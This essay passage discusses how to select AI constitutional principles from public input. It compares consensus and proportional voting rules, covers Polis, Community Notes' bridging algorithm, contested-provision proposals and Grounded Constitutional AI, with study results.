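A proportional list is easy to defend as a meeting agenda, because contradictory items give people something to discuss and they can reject any of them. But when everyone uses the same model, a principle that a large group dislikes also affects the answers that group receives. A consensus rule therefore seems the better choice for a model's default behaviour. However, the developer's other training will determine what the model does when the public's list doesn't settle a question, such as whether to add warnings to medical advice.

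Proportional rules have a stronger case when something matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. Suppose 20 people out of 100 agree with a statement asking for answers that work well with a screen reader, and the other 80 pass. Those passes would give the statement a low GAC, although nobody objects to it. A proportional rule could select it with little downside for anyone else. The organiser would have to check the disagree votes separately, because proportional approval voting treats a pass the same as an objection.

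The 2026 paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* similarly criticizes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. This overlooks each group's ability to block a statement, since every selected statement had at least 72% estimated support in both groups. The criticism is fairer if it means that a minority could block principles but not add one that the other group didn't support.

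### What to do with principles that contradict each other

In the example, the proportional rule ranks the minority's three statements equally, and each contradicts a different majority statement. Whichever two majority statements are on the list, two of the three minority statements would conflict with one of them. The rule does not take the statements' content into account, so it cannot screen out these conflicts.

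Constitutional AI would handle such a conflict badly. If training used the principles for and against medical warnings equally often, each would reward the answers the other penalised, so they would roughly cancel out. The model's behaviour would then depend on its other principles and earlier training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore asks which conflicts a constitution should allow and how to break ties, as well as whose principles it should contain.

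In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose recording the conflict in the constitution itself. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open until someone applies it). A contested provision would have a main version and one or more minority versions of equal standing, with a note of who proposed each and why. The same body should draft all the versions, because otherwise the minority versions would probably be worse written.

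Beltoft and colleagues set three conditions to keep this label from becoming a way to avoid hard decisions. The disagreement must persist after informed discussion, belong to an identifiable part of the public, and concern values rather than facts. Polis votes could help with the second condition, but they cannot show what people would think after a discussion.

A model could then describe the range of reasonable positions on a contested provision, follow the main version unless an operator chooses a minority one, or hand the decision to a human. For medical warnings, the main version might be to include them, with an option to turn them off. This would probably satisfy more people than training one model on both principles. Beltoft and colleagues have tested their revision process only in a simulation. The constitution stayed stable even if half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as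 well-intentioned people held 75% of the seats on the deciding body. The simulation does not show whether real users would accept a model that treats some principles as contested.

Other proposals deal with disagreement when the model answers. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a jury of models votes on several candidate answers, with each model trained to predict a particular person's preferences. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies proportional representation to the perspectives that go into an answer. Neither approach needs one list of principles that fits every case. But someone still has to choose the jury or the perspectives, and the public can't read the rules in advance as they can with a constitution.

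### Proportional rules and missing votes

A proportional rule depends on which statements the same people support, and this is hard to determine from sparse votes. Suppose half the participants support only statement 1 and the other half support only statements 2 and 3. All three have 50% support. A proportional list of two must include statement 1, but the percentages alone don't show that its supporters are different from those of the other two. Only votes from people who voted on at least two of the statements can show which statements share supporters.

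Halpern and colleagues prove that if a platform decides in advance which statements to show people, then for some list lengths the number of voters it needs grows with at least the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the statements would multiply the requirement by about 2,000. They propose choosing what each new participant sees based on earlier votes, which would mean replacing or sharing Polis's routing.

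They tested it on 13 Polis datasets with lists of five, seven and ten statements, using software to predict the missing votes. Each simulated participant voted on 20 statements. Their best method reached a score high enough to guarantee proportional representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the most popular statements, with access to all the votes, reached that score in 62% of cases, even though the researchers had first removed every statement with more than 60% approval because such statements make the guarantee trivial. They did not test GAC.

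Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared more rules, using answers about protests that Americans had written on Remesh, a commercial platform similar to Polis. They counted a participant as unrepresented if that person agreed with nothing on the selected list. On the two questions that divided people most, ranking by total approval did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse. Ranking statements by their lowest agreement rate in any political group did consistently better than total approval, but proportional rules usually left fewer people unrepresented when the list was very short. As one would expect, the lowest-agreement rule found the statements with the broadest support across groups.

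These results also held for votes from an online citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom, where no votes were missing. They are only partly relevant to Polis, because the groups were based on how participants described their own politics, while Polis groups participants by clustering their votes.

An organiser can also combine the aims. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* ranks comments by a quality such as civility, but requires the selection to satisfy justified representation. If there are n participants and k places, any n/k people who all agree with some statement must include at least one person who agrees with a selected statement. This standard is weak. In the example above, where n/k is 20, the two popular statements already meet it because everyone agrees with at least one of them.

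For the same reason, a proportional guarantee might have changed little in the American experiment. The constitution drew on about 113 statements, so a bloc of 200 among the 1,002 participants would be entitled to roughly 22. An average member of either opinion group agreed with at least 72% of the selected statements, or about 81, so a bloc would have had to be very unusual to fall below 22. Proportional rules matter most when the list is short or when the organiser first sets aside the statements nearly everyone supports. Doing that here would probably have brought in some of the contested principles that the Public constitution lacks.

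### Do people feel better represented?

The most direct comparison with Polis is a randomised trial in Venkat's (2024) MIT master's thesis, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*. The trial used a nationally representative sample to compare Polis's summary, which is based on its opinion groups, with two alternatives. One used an algorithm from social choice theory to cover all perspectives. The other used a theory of argumentation to keep statements within a perspective from opposing each other.

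Participants consistently judged that the social-choice summaries represented their concerns better than Polis's did. The thesis's abstract doesn't quantify the advantage. Venkat cautions that the method needs more theoretical work before it is fully suited to real consultations.

The random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of separate consultations. But the question favours a method designed to represent everyone's concerns. People might answer differently if asked which list they would accept as rules for a chatbot that everybody uses, because they would have to consider the statements they disliked as well as those they supported.

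*Generative Social Choice* (2023) uses a language model to write the statements, then selects a proportional set. In a trial on abortion policy, 84 of 100 representative US residents felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by a list of five statements. This figure doesn't separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of well-written statements.

### Community Notes and rules without groups

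A rule can also look for agreement across divides without sorting people into groups. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, works this way. Users write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. An early version published a note if 84% of its ratings were helpful, but researchers warned that coordinated users could abuse such a rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, describe the model that replaced it. It predicts each rating as

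rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale. Their product raises the prediction if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

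The software learns all these values from the ratings by reducing its prediction errors, and it also penalises large values. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the penalty on iᵤ and iₙ is five times that on the positions (0.15 against 0.03). Ratings are therefore explained by people's viewpoints as far as possible, and a note gets a high score only if viewpoints cannot explain its support. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if it scores 0.40 or above and as unhelpful if it scores −0.08 or below.

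To apply this to the eight chatbot statements, suppose the majority sits at +1 on the scale and the minority at −1, μ is 0.5, and an agree vote counts as 1 and a disagree vote as 0. Ignoring the penalties and differences in generosity, the honesty statement scores 0.45 and the uncertainty statement 0.40, so both just qualify. The other six score zero, whether the majority or the minority supports them, because the participants' positions fully explain the votes.

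This removes several of Polis's arbitrary choices. Nobody has to decide how many groups there are, and a person near the middle is no longer counted as a full member of one side. Wojcik and colleagues present the lack of clustering assumptions as an advantage over Polis. They also surveyed people of different political affiliations, who found the selected notes more helpful than those chosen by the 84% rule.

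The model requires choosing a number of scales instead of a number of groups. X uses one scale to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and concluded that one scale is too few. In a separate test on later ratings, adding a second scale reduced prediction errors by 6%, while adding a third made almost no difference. They interpret the main scale as left against right and the second as trust in institutions.

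Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second scale, institutional trust, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding this scale would not by itself lead X to publish more of the notes furthest from neutral, because their helpfulness scores were low in both versions of the model. X would first have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides or only one. A similar question arose in Polis's Uber conversation, where the two groups reflected different views on the company but not the separate disagreement about regulation.

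The penalties and the 0.40 cut-off in X's Community Notes are also choices. The penalties pull people with few ratings towards the centre of the scale, so they would matter more in a Polis conversation, which typically has thousands of votes, not millions. The system's results can also change. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed later lost their helpful status, partly because people who disagreed with the author rated the notes down once they became visible. A consultation that closes before it publishes its results would avoid that problem.

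### Newer ways to draw AI principles from the public

Researchers have also begun to derive principles from what people write about AI, without asking them to vote on each other's statements. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, call their method Grounded Constitutional AI. It uses two existing collections of text: the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another, and survey responses about the values AI should follow. The method has four steps:

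1. A language model rewrites each reason or value as one or more general principles.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the most typical principles in each group.
4. The software scores the summaries and selects the best, in this case five from each source.

For the survey responses, the grouping step uses a proportional method intended to keep less common values under consideration. The final step can still drop them, because it selects the groups whose members are most similar in meaning, as a rough substitute for consensus.

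Bell and colleagues asked 51 people to compare the resulting ten principles with ten from Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method that infers principles only from people's choices between answers. Forty-one preferred the new list for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. This is good evidence that asking people for their reasons and values helps, but the study did not test whether the method beats Polis.

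When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the new list's clear advantage disappeared. People evidently judge a constitution partly by how its principles work together. Polis scores each statement separately, so it cannot measure this. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar problem in constitutions derived from people's choices between answers. Picking the principles with the best individual scores produced several near-duplicates, so the researchers added principles that corrected the errors of those already selected.

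Bell and colleagues warn that their lists are only candidates. The scores are far removed from direct human input, and the people whose words went into the principles never saw them, so developers should ask the public to discuss and ratify a list before training a model on it. Polis does provide direct human input, since people vote on the statements before anyone selects them. A developer could draft principles with Bell and colleagues' method, add them to a Polis conversation alongside participants' own statements, and then hold a final vote on the complete list.
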